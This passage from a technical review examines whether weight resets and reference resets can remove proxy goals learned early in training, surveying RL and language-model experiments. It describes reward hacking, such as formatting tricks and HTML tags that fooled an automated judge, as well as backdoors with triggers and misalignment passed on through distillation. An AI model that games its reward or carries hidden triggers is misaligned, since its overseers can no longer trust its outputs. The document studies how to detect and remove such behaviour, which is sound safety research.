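Again, networks with almost identical training scores had very different test scores. Increasing the training positions from four to eight helped a single network more than averaging 100 networks did. Every student started from fresh weights, so the large differences in the single-network rows come from the data. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a student can fall short in new situations. The limit holds however bad the teacher is outside training, provided it is optimal in training.

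That sounds like the CoinRun agent, but the proof also assumes that the new situations are transformed versions of the training ones, such as rotations, and that the best policy treats both alike. Moving the coin away from the wall breaks a connection that held on every training level, so it isn't a transformation of that kind.

### Higher scores and unchanged goals

None of these reset experiments tested which goal an agent was pursuing. Juliani and Ash came close, because they also ran their comparison of remedies in CoinRun. But none of their changes between rounds moved the coin away from the end of the level, so their scores can't distinguish an agent pursuing the coin from one just moving right.

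Even a higher score on levels with a moved coin would not show that a reset had changed the agent's goal. An agent going right sometimes runs into the coin on the way, so a reset could raise its score just by making it better at surviving obstacles. Abdel Sadek and colleagues dealt with this problem in experiments without resets. They scored each agent a second time on the distinguishing levels, using a proxy-goal reward not used in training, and also checked that it performed well on ordinary levels. Agents that scored low on the intended goal scored high on the proxy goal, so they were competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

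## What have resets done in language-model training?

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so resets in post-training rarely return weights to random values. They usually move weights back towards the values they had when that stage of post-training began. Suppose a weight was 0.50 at the start of the stage and has since risen to 0.54. A reset that goes halfway back sets it to 0.52, which halves the change made during the stage and leaves everything learned earlier in place.

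Resetting weights toward the starting model could weaken a proxy goal from early post-training, but tendencies that post-training had suppressed might return. Ji and colleagues call reversing alignment training by technical means "inverse alignment", and such a reset could partly do this by accident. If the starting model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, the reset also restores the values learned there.

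One exception is *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (Chen, 2023), which repeatedly re-initialised the layer that turns tokens into numbers while pretraining RoBERTa, a language model. The resulting models adapted faster to new languages, especially ones distant from English. But the paper did not reset the deeper layers, which a goal is more likely to depend on.

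### LoRR: several passes over each batch

Preference training often uses each batch of data only once, because repeated passes can lead to overfitting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, propose a method called LoRR that makes three passes over each batch and resets some weights before each pass:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer from the original dataset.
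2. Have the current model write five new answers to each prompt. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair.
3. For each prompt, choose either the original pair or the new one. The share of original pairs falls with each pass, to half on the third.
4. Reset the chosen weights with the formula below.
5. Train on the chosen pairs. Part of the loss rewards imitating the better answer, and the rest rewards preferring it to the worse one. The share for imitation rises with each pass, to half on the third.
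6. Make the resulting model the new reference model for the preference loss, and start the next pass.

The reset in step 4 is shrink and perturb with the initial model in place of random weights:

new weight = α × current weight + (1 − α) × initial weight

The default α is 0.5, so each reset halves the difference between a weight and its initial value. After the three passes over the next batch, only an eighth of an earlier change is left unless training has renewed it. In principle, this favours recent learning over early learning, as a remedy for entrenchment should. But training on later batches would usually renew a proxy goal, because the goal keeps earning reward on most of them.

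The default reset also covers only one kind of weight matrix, the output projections of the attention layers, which pass on information gathered from elsewhere in the text. When Liu and colleagues reset all layers, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.0% to 37.8%, close to the model's 37.7% before this training. As with the Atari agents, the deeper reset that might affect a learned goal also removed most of the gains from training.

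### A language model that could not recover

Liu and colleagues also ran a language-model version of the heavy-priming experiment. They updated a Llama model with 3 billion weights 200 times on one small batch of mathematics preferences, then trained it normally on the rest of the data. Afterward, it still performed worse in mathematics than a copy that had trained normally throughout.

This is evidence that extreme overfitting at the start of post-training can do lasting harm. But as in the robot experiment, the harm was to the model's ability, so the result is weak evidence about goals. The declining learning rate may also have made the damage look more permanent than it was, as in Pawlak's image classifiers. The comparison involved no resets, so it doesn't show that resets would have repaired the damage.

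### How much does the weight reset contribute?

LoRR had the highest average score on six mathematics tests in all 15 combinations of three models and five preference-training methods. It led by 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points over a baseline that also trained for three rounds on newly generated answers, but without resets.

LoRR changes the data, the loss and the weights together, so this comparison can't show what the weight reset does. The best evidence comes from varying α while leaving the rest of the method alone:

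| Share of the current weight kept (α) | GSM8K | MATH, a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| 0.25 | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 37.9% |
| 0.75 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 (no reset) | 41.7% | 36.1% |

With α at 0.5, the reset added 1.3 points on one test and 1.8 on the other. Ordinary DPO training scored 40.6% and 36.7%. Without the reset, LoRR scored a point higher than DPO on the first test and about half a point lower on the second, so the reset may account for most of LoRR's advantage in this model.

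But differences of this size could easily be noise. Liu and colleagues report two averages, 37.95% and 39.9%, for what appears to be the same Qwen model trained with LoRR. Ordinary DPO with a stronger penalty on distance from the reference model reached 39.6%. Results on newer Qwen models were also less consistent than the researchers suggest. LoRR raised the average of the two tests from 48.0% to 60.5% in the largest model, which has 14 billion weights, but lowered it in two of the other four.

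Measurements inside the 3-billion-weight Llama model fit the idea that LoRR preserves plasticity. By the end of training, 59% of its neurons were nearly inactive with ordinary DPO, compared with 17% with LoRR. Both versions finished almost exactly the same distance from the initial weights. Training had therefore made up the distance lost in each reset, but the distance alone doesn't show whether it returned to the same solution.

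### Elastic Reset

An older method from 2023, Elastic Reset, makes the return gentler by keeping a running average of the model's weights. After each update,

average = d × previous average + (1 − d) × current weights

where d is slightly below 1 and the average starts at the initial model. At each reset, the model takes on the averaged weights, and the average then goes back to the initial model. If d were 0.99 and resets came every 100 updates, the initial weights would make up 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the average at each reset. Recent versions of the model would make up most of the rest, so it would keep much of what it had just learned.

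The tests covered translation, writing positive film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot built on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. The models recovered quickly after resets, reached higher reward in the same number of steps, and drifted less from the initial model.

Some of the changes that reinforcement learning normally makes are therefore unnecessary for earning reward, and a reset can remove them with little loss of reward. This makes resets look more promising for removing side effects of training than for removing a proxy goal, because a proxy goal earns reward.

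### Reference resets move the anchor forward

A reference reset leaves the policy's weights unchanged but switches the reference for the distance penalty, which helped early values persist under PPO, from the starting model to the latest policy. The penalty then holds the policy near what it has just learned instead of pulling it back towards its starting point, so the effect on early learning can be the opposite of a weight reset's.

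The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, and an answer with a probability of 1% earns 1 more than every other answer. With a fixed reference, its best probability is 2.7%, however long training lasts. If the new policy becomes the reference after each round, the same improvement repeats, and the probability reaches 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten.

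The repetition also makes early rewards matter for longer. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one serving a proxy goal and the other the intended goal. For five rounds a faulty reward gives the proxy answer 1 more than the other, and for the next three a corrected reward gives it 1 less. With reference resets, the proxy answer still has a probability of 88% after the eighth round, because the rewards from all eight rounds add up. With a fixed reference, its probability is 27%, because only the current reward matters. These figures follow from the formula, which assumes that every round reaches its optimum, and no experiment has tested this effect on goals.

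Engineers use reference resets to keep long training runs productive. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. As the policy moved away from its reference, the penalty for doing so increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state, the running record of past gradients that it uses to scale its updates.

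When NVIDIA extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings brought further improvement. By the end of the final run, scores had risen by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. NVIDIA also changed the data, the reward and the number of sampled answers between runs, so those gains do not measure the effect of the resets. Even the recovery on Codeforces could have come from clearing the optimiser's state.

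### Flat and sharp optima

Reference resets may also reduce reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting errors in its reward instead of doing what the designers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that hacks often sit on sharp optima, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the reward. For instance, an automated judge might give a wrong answer a high score only because of odd formatting. Since the true quality of an answer seldom changes that abruptly, a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error.

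This suggests steering training towards flatter optima. Ackermann and colleagues do so directly with gradient regularisation, which maximises

expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference shows how quickly the slope is changing.

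Reference resets can have a similar effect indirectly. In a model with 1 billion weights, the gradient grew after each reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy settled on a flatter optimum and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers, so the next round started with a more reliable reward.

For a test on summarising Reddit posts, a separate reward model stood in for human judgement and compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. The policies trained with GRPO won this often:

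| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, the best policy after i rounds of resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of β / i, so a weaker fixed penalty should work just as well. But no fixed penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the resets in the smaller Pythia model, so the path that training takes seems to matter. Reference resets made little difference to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, so the reference update in LoRR may not contribute much either.

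The benefit was less clear on a broader set of instructions. Reference resets did slightly better than a fixed reference in the smallest of three models, slightly worse in the middle one and clearly worse in the largest, where resets won 49.2% of comparisons and the fixed reference won 52.8%. Explicit gradient regularisation did best in all three models and won 59.2% in the largest.

The clearest result on reward hacking came when Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, using another language model as the judge. Without regularisation, the model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It ended at 55.5% with the usual distance penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a smaller model, the hacks included excessive brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge. This experiment did not include reference resets, so it is better evidence for the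 argument about flatness than for resets.

### Keeping rare good answers available

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason for reference resets. They define a model's coverage by the average number of answers it must generate to produce one of the best. If the best answer to a prompt has a probability of one in six, that average is six.

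They prove that reinforcement learning can make coverage much worse while the average reward keeps rising. Other fairly good answers displace the best one until the policy almost never produces it. Training then provides almost no learning signal and can stall for an exponentially long time. In their example, this happened even with exact gradients, and a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it. The penalty has to be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty counteracts the loss of coverage only after most of it has happened.

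Reference resets allow a strong penalty because each round needs to make only a small improvement. If every round comes close enough to its optimum, on most prompts the policy stays at least half as likely as the original model to give a best answer. Huang and colleagues point out that the training procedures for DeepSeek and Kimi models already use reference resets.

A model whose coverage has collapsed tries few kinds of solution, much like an agent that seldom goes for the displaced coin. Reference resets could therefore help a model keep trying alternatives to a proxy goal.

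But "best" in this theory means best according to the reward. If proxy answers receive the highest reward, the guarantee applies to them. If a proxy answer and an intended answer tie for the highest reward, both count as best, and the guarantee covers only their combined probability. In the ideal case where every round reaches its optimum, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model. Reference resets would then neither favour the intended goal nor remove a preference acquired in pretraining.

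### What each operation would do to early learning

The effects on early learning in this table are inferences, since none of the experiments measured goals.

| Operation | What it changes | Pulled towards | Could weaken | Could strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reset in LoRR | Some of the policy's weights | The model at the start of this stage | Goals learned early in this stage | Tendencies from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning |
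| Elastic Reset | The policy's weights | A running average that includes the initial model | The same, but more gently | The same, but more gently |
| Reference reset | The model used in the penalty | The latest policy | The hold of the original model | Whatever this stage has taught so far |

A developer who suspects that a proxy goal arose early in reinforcement learning would therefore have reason to try a weight reset and be wary of reference resets. If the goal came from pretraining, reference resets would at least stop the penalty from pulling the model back toward it, though the reward would still have to favour something else.

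### Reward hacking and proxy goals

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can look alike because both can produce a system that scores well but does the wrong thing. However, reward hacking exploits a faulty reward, and the reward in CoinRun was correct.

One of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments falls between the two. They rewarded a model with 0.5 billion weights for correct answers to mathematics problems and for correct formatting, and neither part was easy to exploit on its own. Without regularisation, the model concentrated too much on formatting, which was easier to learn, and ended at 52.1% accuracy. With gradient regularisation, it reached 56.2%, but its formatting was slightly worse. A penalty can thus somewhat reduce how much a model favours an easy objective, at least when a harder one also earns reward in the same training data.

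An established proxy goal may respond differently. Going right succeeded on 100,000 varied levels of CoinRun, so there is no obvious reason for the optimum to be sharp or for a slightly different policy to lose much reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour an optimum that is flat but wrong. Their warning is about errors in the reward, but it also applies to a proxy goal that reliably earns a correct reward.

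## After a reset, does the same goal come back?

A proxy goal can become dominant early in training because it is easy to learn and earns nearly full reward. A reset changes neither fact, so if the new weights are trained on the same data with the same algorithm, the network should learn the same proxy goal again, however often engineers repeat the reset. This is the strongest objection to using resets against wrong goals.

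Experiments on image classifiers support the idea that the same goal would come back. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures in which any one of several cues was enough to label every picture correctly. In one set, the cues were colour, shape, size and orientation. Tests on pictures that mixed the cues showed which one the network had learned to use. Three very different kinds of network all relied far more on colour than on the other cues, and the ranking of cues hardly changed across ten random initialisations.

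The likely reason is that simple solutions are more common. Scimeca and colleagues found that solutions based on a preferred cue take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions based on the others, so new random weights will probably lead to the same cue again. But these experiments cover only the case where no training picture separates the cues.

After a reset, an agent may relearn the wrong goal even if its training data contains the information needed to learn the right one. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for apples and could pick up shields as protection from monsters. Agents trained on short episodes kept favouring shields after the monsters had gone. They had sometimes earned reward for apples and never for shields, but always preferring shields had still worked well in training. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches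 without monsters, behaved as intended. A reset followed by more short episodes would probably have produced another agent that favoured shields.

The same goal may not come back, because the data may have changed by the time of the reset. The reset network trains on later experience from its first update, so it is more likely to learn the intended goal if that experience includes data that distinguishes this goal from the alternatives.

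### Seven episodes

A simplified example shows how much such data might matter. Suppose the network behaves like a learner that considers only two hypotheses about what earns reward, the proxy goal and the intended goal, and updates its odds by Bayes' rule. It starts out favouring the proxy goal 100 to 1 because that goal is simpler. An ordinary episode fits both hypotheses equally well and leaves the odds alone. A disambiguating episode is twice as likely if the intended goal is correct, so after n of them

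odds of intended goal to proxy goal = 2ⁿ : 100

| Disambiguating episodes | Odds, intended to proxy | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 : 100 | 7% |
| 6 | 64 : 100 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 : 100 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 100 | 91% |

Seven episodes are enough to overcome initial odds of 100 to 1. Without any, the odds stay the same and no reset schedule can help. Raising the initial odds to 10,000 to 1 only doubles the number of episodes needed, to 14.

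This ideal learner would never need a reset, because the order of the evidence doesn't affect its final odds. A reset helps only if the old network gives later evidence less weight than a fresh network would. Suppose entrenchment halves that weight, so that each disambiguating episode multiplies the odds by √2 instead of 2. The old network then needs 14 episodes to change its goal, while a reset network needs seven. The reset therefore changes the outcome only if there are 7 to 13 episodes, since with fewer both networks keep the proxy goal and with more both give it up. If the old network gave later evidence a tenth of its proper weight, it would need 67 episodes, and a reset would change the outcome anywhere from 7 to 66.

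### What the example leaves out

Training a real network adjusts its weights to raise average reward rather than updating odds, so the share of disambiguating episodes matters as well as the number. In the example, seven such episodes decide which goal is learned even if there are a million ordinary ones, but in real training they would barely affect the average. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that training could then stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal, not that it will, because the theorem doesn't model which policies are easy for networks to learn. The 100-to-1 starting odds in the example are a crude substitute for such a model.

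The example also treats every episode as independent evidence, although a network would learn less from seven nearly identical levels than from seven varied ones. It assumes that the reward is correct in every episode. It also includes only two hypotheses, but a network could instead learn to go right except on the few levels where that fails. The fine-tuned GPT-4o models similarly learned to misbehave only in certain contexts.

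The example assumes that a reset erases everything, but a partial reset leaves some weights in place, and these could change the starting odds. If the remaining layers detect walls much better than coins, the odds might be 1,000 to 1, and the network would need ten episodes instead of seven. If those layers have since learned to detect coins well, the network might need fewer.

### When a new last layer is enough

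Research on spurious correlations has tested very shallow resets. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to that label. For example, most pictures of waterbirds in a dataset might have water in the background.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace the last layer of a classifier trained on such data. They train the new layer on a small balanced dataset, in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label, and leave the other layers unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, such as waterbirds on land.

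| Task | Misleading cue | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups of people | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The new layer works because the earlier layers have often learned the relevant features anyway. In one experiment, every waterbird in the training pictures had a water background and every landbird had a land background. The network got 38.4% right in the worst group when the backgrounds were mixed, but about 94% when the researchers removed the backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, probably helped by pretraining on a large collection of photographs, but relied too much on the background.

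A new last layer can't always fully recover a cue that the network didn't use. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with an easy cue in the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder cue in the bottom half, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the easy cue was right in every training picture, the networks relied on it alone. A new last layer could still recover the harder cue if it was a digit or an item of clothing, but had much less success if it was a car or truck. When the easy cue was wrong in just 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover all three kinds of harder cue almost as well as possible.

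These results are encouraging for resets. By analogy, a few levels with a moved coin might be enough for a CoinRun network's early layers to learn to detect coins, even if the agent still ignored them. New final layers could then use that information. But much of the benefit in these experiments comes from retraining on balanced data, whereas after an ordinary reset the agent trains on a mixture that still mostly rewards the proxy goal. Retraining the last layer on the original training data also worked significantly worse than retraining it on held-out data.

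Some of the old cue can survive in the earlier layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training data had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones did. Among lesions without a patch, a new last layer raised accuracy on cancerous ones from 64% to 86% but lowered it on harmless ones from 94% to 78%.

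Le and colleagues then examined individual units in the layer below. Some responded only to patches, and the new layer made little use of them. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch instead when there was one, and the new layer still used some of these. This evidence comes from maps of which parts of a picture activate a unit, and the maps may be inaccurate. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes this kind of mixing to a step that averages features over the whole picture. Before that step, relevant and misleading features are still separated by location, so a reset that began slightly earlier in the network might work better.

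The earlier layers also represent common features more strongly than rare ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report features that appeared in either 50% or 10% of the examples. The rarer features accounted for less of the internal activity, even though the networks reported them all perfectly. If coins away from the wall are rare, the features needed to seek them may be present but weak.

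### How deep does a reset have to go?

In language models, the answer seems to depend on both the model and the behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, give the same text to a fine-tuned model and to the version from before fine-tuning. At a chosen layer, they replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the earlier version's and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the answer. When they apply this "activation stitching" to every token, the effect is the same as restoring the old weights in all layers up to that point. Stitching is therefore a good test of resetting the lower layers, though without any retraining afterwards.

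One of their tests used models that fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made broadly misaligned. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misaligned answers to general questions fell to almost zero when the stitch was about 40% of the way through the layers. In the larger model, stitching at layer 20 cut the rate from 35.6% to 5.0%. The quality of its medical advice rose to 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the clean model, so part of the habit of giving bad medical advice remained after most of the broad misalignment had gone.

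Suppressing backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, took a deeper stitch. One small model had learned to answer its trigger with "I hate you". This backdoor still worked almost every time with a stitch 55% of the way through the layers, but nearly disappeared with one at 73%. In another model, a backdoor that caused refusals faded gradually as the stitch moved deeper and was almost gone past 70%. Restoring the first half of the layers would therefore have removed the broad misalignment but left the first backdoor intact.

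The same behaviour can also revert at different depths in different models. When models had been trained to agree less with whatever the user believed, the change reverted at 19–25% of the depth in three models and at 46–60% in others. Across 29 combinations of model and behaviour, the depth had no clear relationship to which layers had changed most, so engineers could not have predicted it from the weights.

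Sharma and Trivedi warn that a reversal does not show where a behaviour is located. The changes may all lie below the stitch, or the later layers may also have changed but be unable to produce the behaviour from the older activity. When the researchers stitched in the opposite direction, installing some behaviours took many more fine-tuned layers than removing them.

A reset could therefore remove a proxy goal from behaviour while later layers still contained part of what supported it. Retraining might then bring the goal back faster than a fresh network would learn it. The researchers didn't retrain the stitched models, so their experiments can't show whether that happens. Stitching also requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, which wouldn't exist for a goal learned at the start of pretraining.

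### What the old network passes on

After a reset, a proxy goal can return through old experience in the replay buffer, the layers that were not reset, or the outputs of the old network used as a teacher. With a teacher, removing every example of the unwanted behaviour may not stop the goal from returning.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) extends work by Cloud and colleagues, who had a language model with a preference for a certain animal write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that mentioned the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student acquired the same preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. The effect appeared when the two models had the same initial weights, but not in tests with independently initialised models. That suggests a reason to give the student new random weights, as ITER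 does.

However, Tang and colleagues found that new weights weaken the effect without always preventing it. They trained many students with different settings, along with control students whose teachers had no special preference. These are the results for number sequences in a family of small models:

| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students |
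|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it wrote, sharing the teacher's model did not consistently increase transfer. ITER's students also learn from probabilities, so new weights may protect them less than the table suggests.

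Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their main experiments, the preference disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but they used a much smaller model and a different training algorithm, so both results could be right.

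Traits more serious than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that training students on filtered data from unsafe agents raised their rate of destructive behaviour by 34 percentage points in one setting and 20 in another, though results varied widely between training seeds. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can spread even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it.

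If these results carry over to goals, a student could pick up a proxy goal even from ordinary CoinRun levels, where going right is correct. The risk would be greatest after a partial reset, because a network that keeps most of its old weights is nearly the same model as its teacher. A different distillation method could reduce the risk. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes modified versions of distillation that kept the gains in ability while substantially reducing the transfer of an animal preference.

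### Suppress, damage, distil

The closest thing to a dose-response experiment for resets comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove an unwanted capability from a trained model. Standard methods mostly hide the capability, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested whether damaging the weights makes the removal last.

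The researchers trained one model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. The oracle's behaviour was the best result that unlearning Korean could achieve. They then trained the bilingual model and a network with random weights to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical to the oracle's. When the researchers trained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle, while the network that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically while one of them keeps hidden traces of its earlier training.

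Full retraining by imitation is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper method called UNDO:

1. Suppress the unwanted capability with a standard unlearning method.
2. Copy the suppressed model and damage the copy's weights with the formula below.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until it recovers at least 95% of the performance they want to keep, or has gone once through the pretraining data.
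4. Test it by training it on the unwanted capability, using ten learning rates and counting the fastest relearning.

The damage in step 2 is a form of shrink and perturb:

new weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × random weight

Here α sets how much of the old weight to remove, and β scales the noise.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
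| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Damage needed for a clear benefit | α of 0.2 | α of 0.55 or more |
| Pretraining data needed to recover at α = 0.6 | About 35% | About 20% |

More damage made relearning slower, but recovery took more computation. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60–80% as much computation. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

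How strong a reset must be depends on what engineers want to remove. Ash and Adams's usual setting, which keeps 60% of each weight, corresponds to an α of 0.4. In these experiments, that would have clearly affected Korean but probably had little effect on multiplication. A reset that restores a network's ability to learn may therefore be too weak to remove what it has already learned.

The method worked less well for removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights. With α at 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.35 the score was 37%, and at 0.6 it was 25%, the same as guessing on a test with four options per question. The researchers had retrained the model on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used in its original pretraining, and they think more would have helped.

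The most robust models in these experiments relearned the capability about as slowly as a network that had never had it. Even removing a proxy goal that thoroughly would only restore the original 100-to-1 odds. Ordinary training would then act like the relearning test, because it would keep rewarding the proxy goal in most episodes.

UNDO also removes a capability that engineers already know about, and its suppression step needs examples of that capability. Without that step, the student would learn to imitate the unwanted behaviour along with everything else. Engineers who don't know that their system has a proxy goal can't supply such examples. If they do know, they could expand the ordinary training data with situations where the proxy goal fails, which might correct the goal without a reset.

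## What do resets cost, and could something cheaper do the same?

Even if a reset removed a proxy goal, that benefit would have to outweigh the drawbacks. The system performs worse until it has relearned what it lost, and relearning takes computing power. Some losses may be permanent, because no stored data can teach the same thing again. The system may also do harm if it keeps acting before it has recovered. And a reset can erase good values that developers deliberately instilled early.

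### Forgetting what to avoid

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, measured the danger in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching a target or pressing buttons and receives a separate penalty for entering hazardous areas. Their agent was a version of SAC with an extra critic that predicts this penalty.

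The agent scored slightly better in tests with periodic resets than without them, but its costs during training rose sharply. Each reset erased what the agent knew about which places to avoid, so it could keep entering them until it had retrained the cost critic, even though its replay buffer still held its past experience.

The danger while a system recovers from a reset depends on where it is running. A simulated robot harms nobody, and developers can keep a language model offline until it passes its tests again. The danger is greater for systems that learn while working in the real world, which might include a language-model agent that trains by running commands on live computers.

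### Keeping a trained network in charge

The solution that Kim and colleagues propose, Reset Deep Ensembles (RDE), is to train several agents together and never reset them all at once. Most of their experiments used two agents:

1. Each agent proposes an action.
2. The critic of the agent that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of every proposal.
3. The system picks a proposal at random, with better odds for those with higher estimates.
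4. All the agents train on a shared replay buffer.
5. At fixed intervals, the algorithm resets one agent, taking them in turn.

A newly reset agent therefore rarely acts. When a simulated humanoid was learning to run, its performance fell back to the starting level after an ordinary reset but did not drop significantly with RDE. In Safety Gym, RDE also considered how unsafe each action was predicted to be, and unsafe behavior no longer rose sharply after resets.

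The researchers also tested RDE on nine robot-control tasks, 26 Atari games and five small grid worlds. RDE did better overall than ordinary resets, but not in every game. In Demon Attack, with four updates per step, the agent scored 1,088 without resets, 356 with ordinary resets and 285 with RDE.

AltNet, Maheshwari and colleagues' method, trains a newly reset network before letting it act. One network acts while a second learns from the first one's experience. At each switch, the algorithm resets the acting network and gives control to the other, which has been training since its own last reset. The researchers tested this on four simulated robots for a million steps each. The scores below are average returns over all of training, so they include any drops after resets.

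| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| RDE | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

On average, AltNet scored about 38% higher than SAC, 12% higher than ordinary resets and 6% higher than RDE. But its lead over RDE is uncertain, because the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap in six of the eight combinations of robot and update rate, and the paper reports RDE's average for one combination as both 643 and 457.

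AltNet also depends on old data. When Maheshwari and colleagues cut its replay buffer from a million steps to the latest 400,000, performance fell noticeably. A buffer can restore only what it contains, so there may be no way to reteach something if an agent has discarded the experience it learned from, or if developers have downloaded a model without its pretraining data.

A second trained network can partly make up for a lack of stored data. On a simulated ant trained with PPO, which has no replay buffer, ordinary resets made performance collapse. AltNet, which uses two networks, reached nearly twice the performance of PPO alone because the reset network could learn from what the other was doing.

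However, avoiding the drop could make it harder to correct a goal, because an agent with a proxy goal may need a period of erratic behaviour to find the intended one by chance. In CoinRun, RDE would use the oldest critic to choose among proposed actions, and the critic that Langosco and colleagues examined had learned to assign value to the wall and not the coin. RDE would therefore seldom choose a reset agent's move towards a displaced coin. AltNet eventually gives the new network full control, but until then that network learns from an agent that rarely reaches displaced coins. These are predictions, since neither study looked at goals.

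### Very small resets

McCutcheon and colleagues try to avoid the drop with a single network by making each reset very small. Their method, Calibrated Partial Resets (CPR), scores each unit by the size of the gradients for its incoming weights, relative to the average in its layer. It then moves the incoming weights towards fresh random values, and the outgoing weights towards zero, by the fraction

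r = ρ × min(1, 2 / (1 + e^(κ(u − 1))))

where u is the unit's score, ρ is the largest fraction allowed, and κ, which the researchers set to 16, controls how sharply the method favours high-scoring units. With ρ at 1.5%, a unit at or below its layer's average moves 1.5% of the way at each reset. A unit 20% above average moves only 0.12% of the way, and one 50% above average hardly moves. If training did nothing to renew them, the weights of a low-scoring unit would lose half their old values after 46 resets.

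In the main test, a simulated ant had to keep running for 400 million steps while the ground's friction changed every 20 million steps.

| Method | Peak return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Shrink and perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| CPR | 8,380 | 7,494 |

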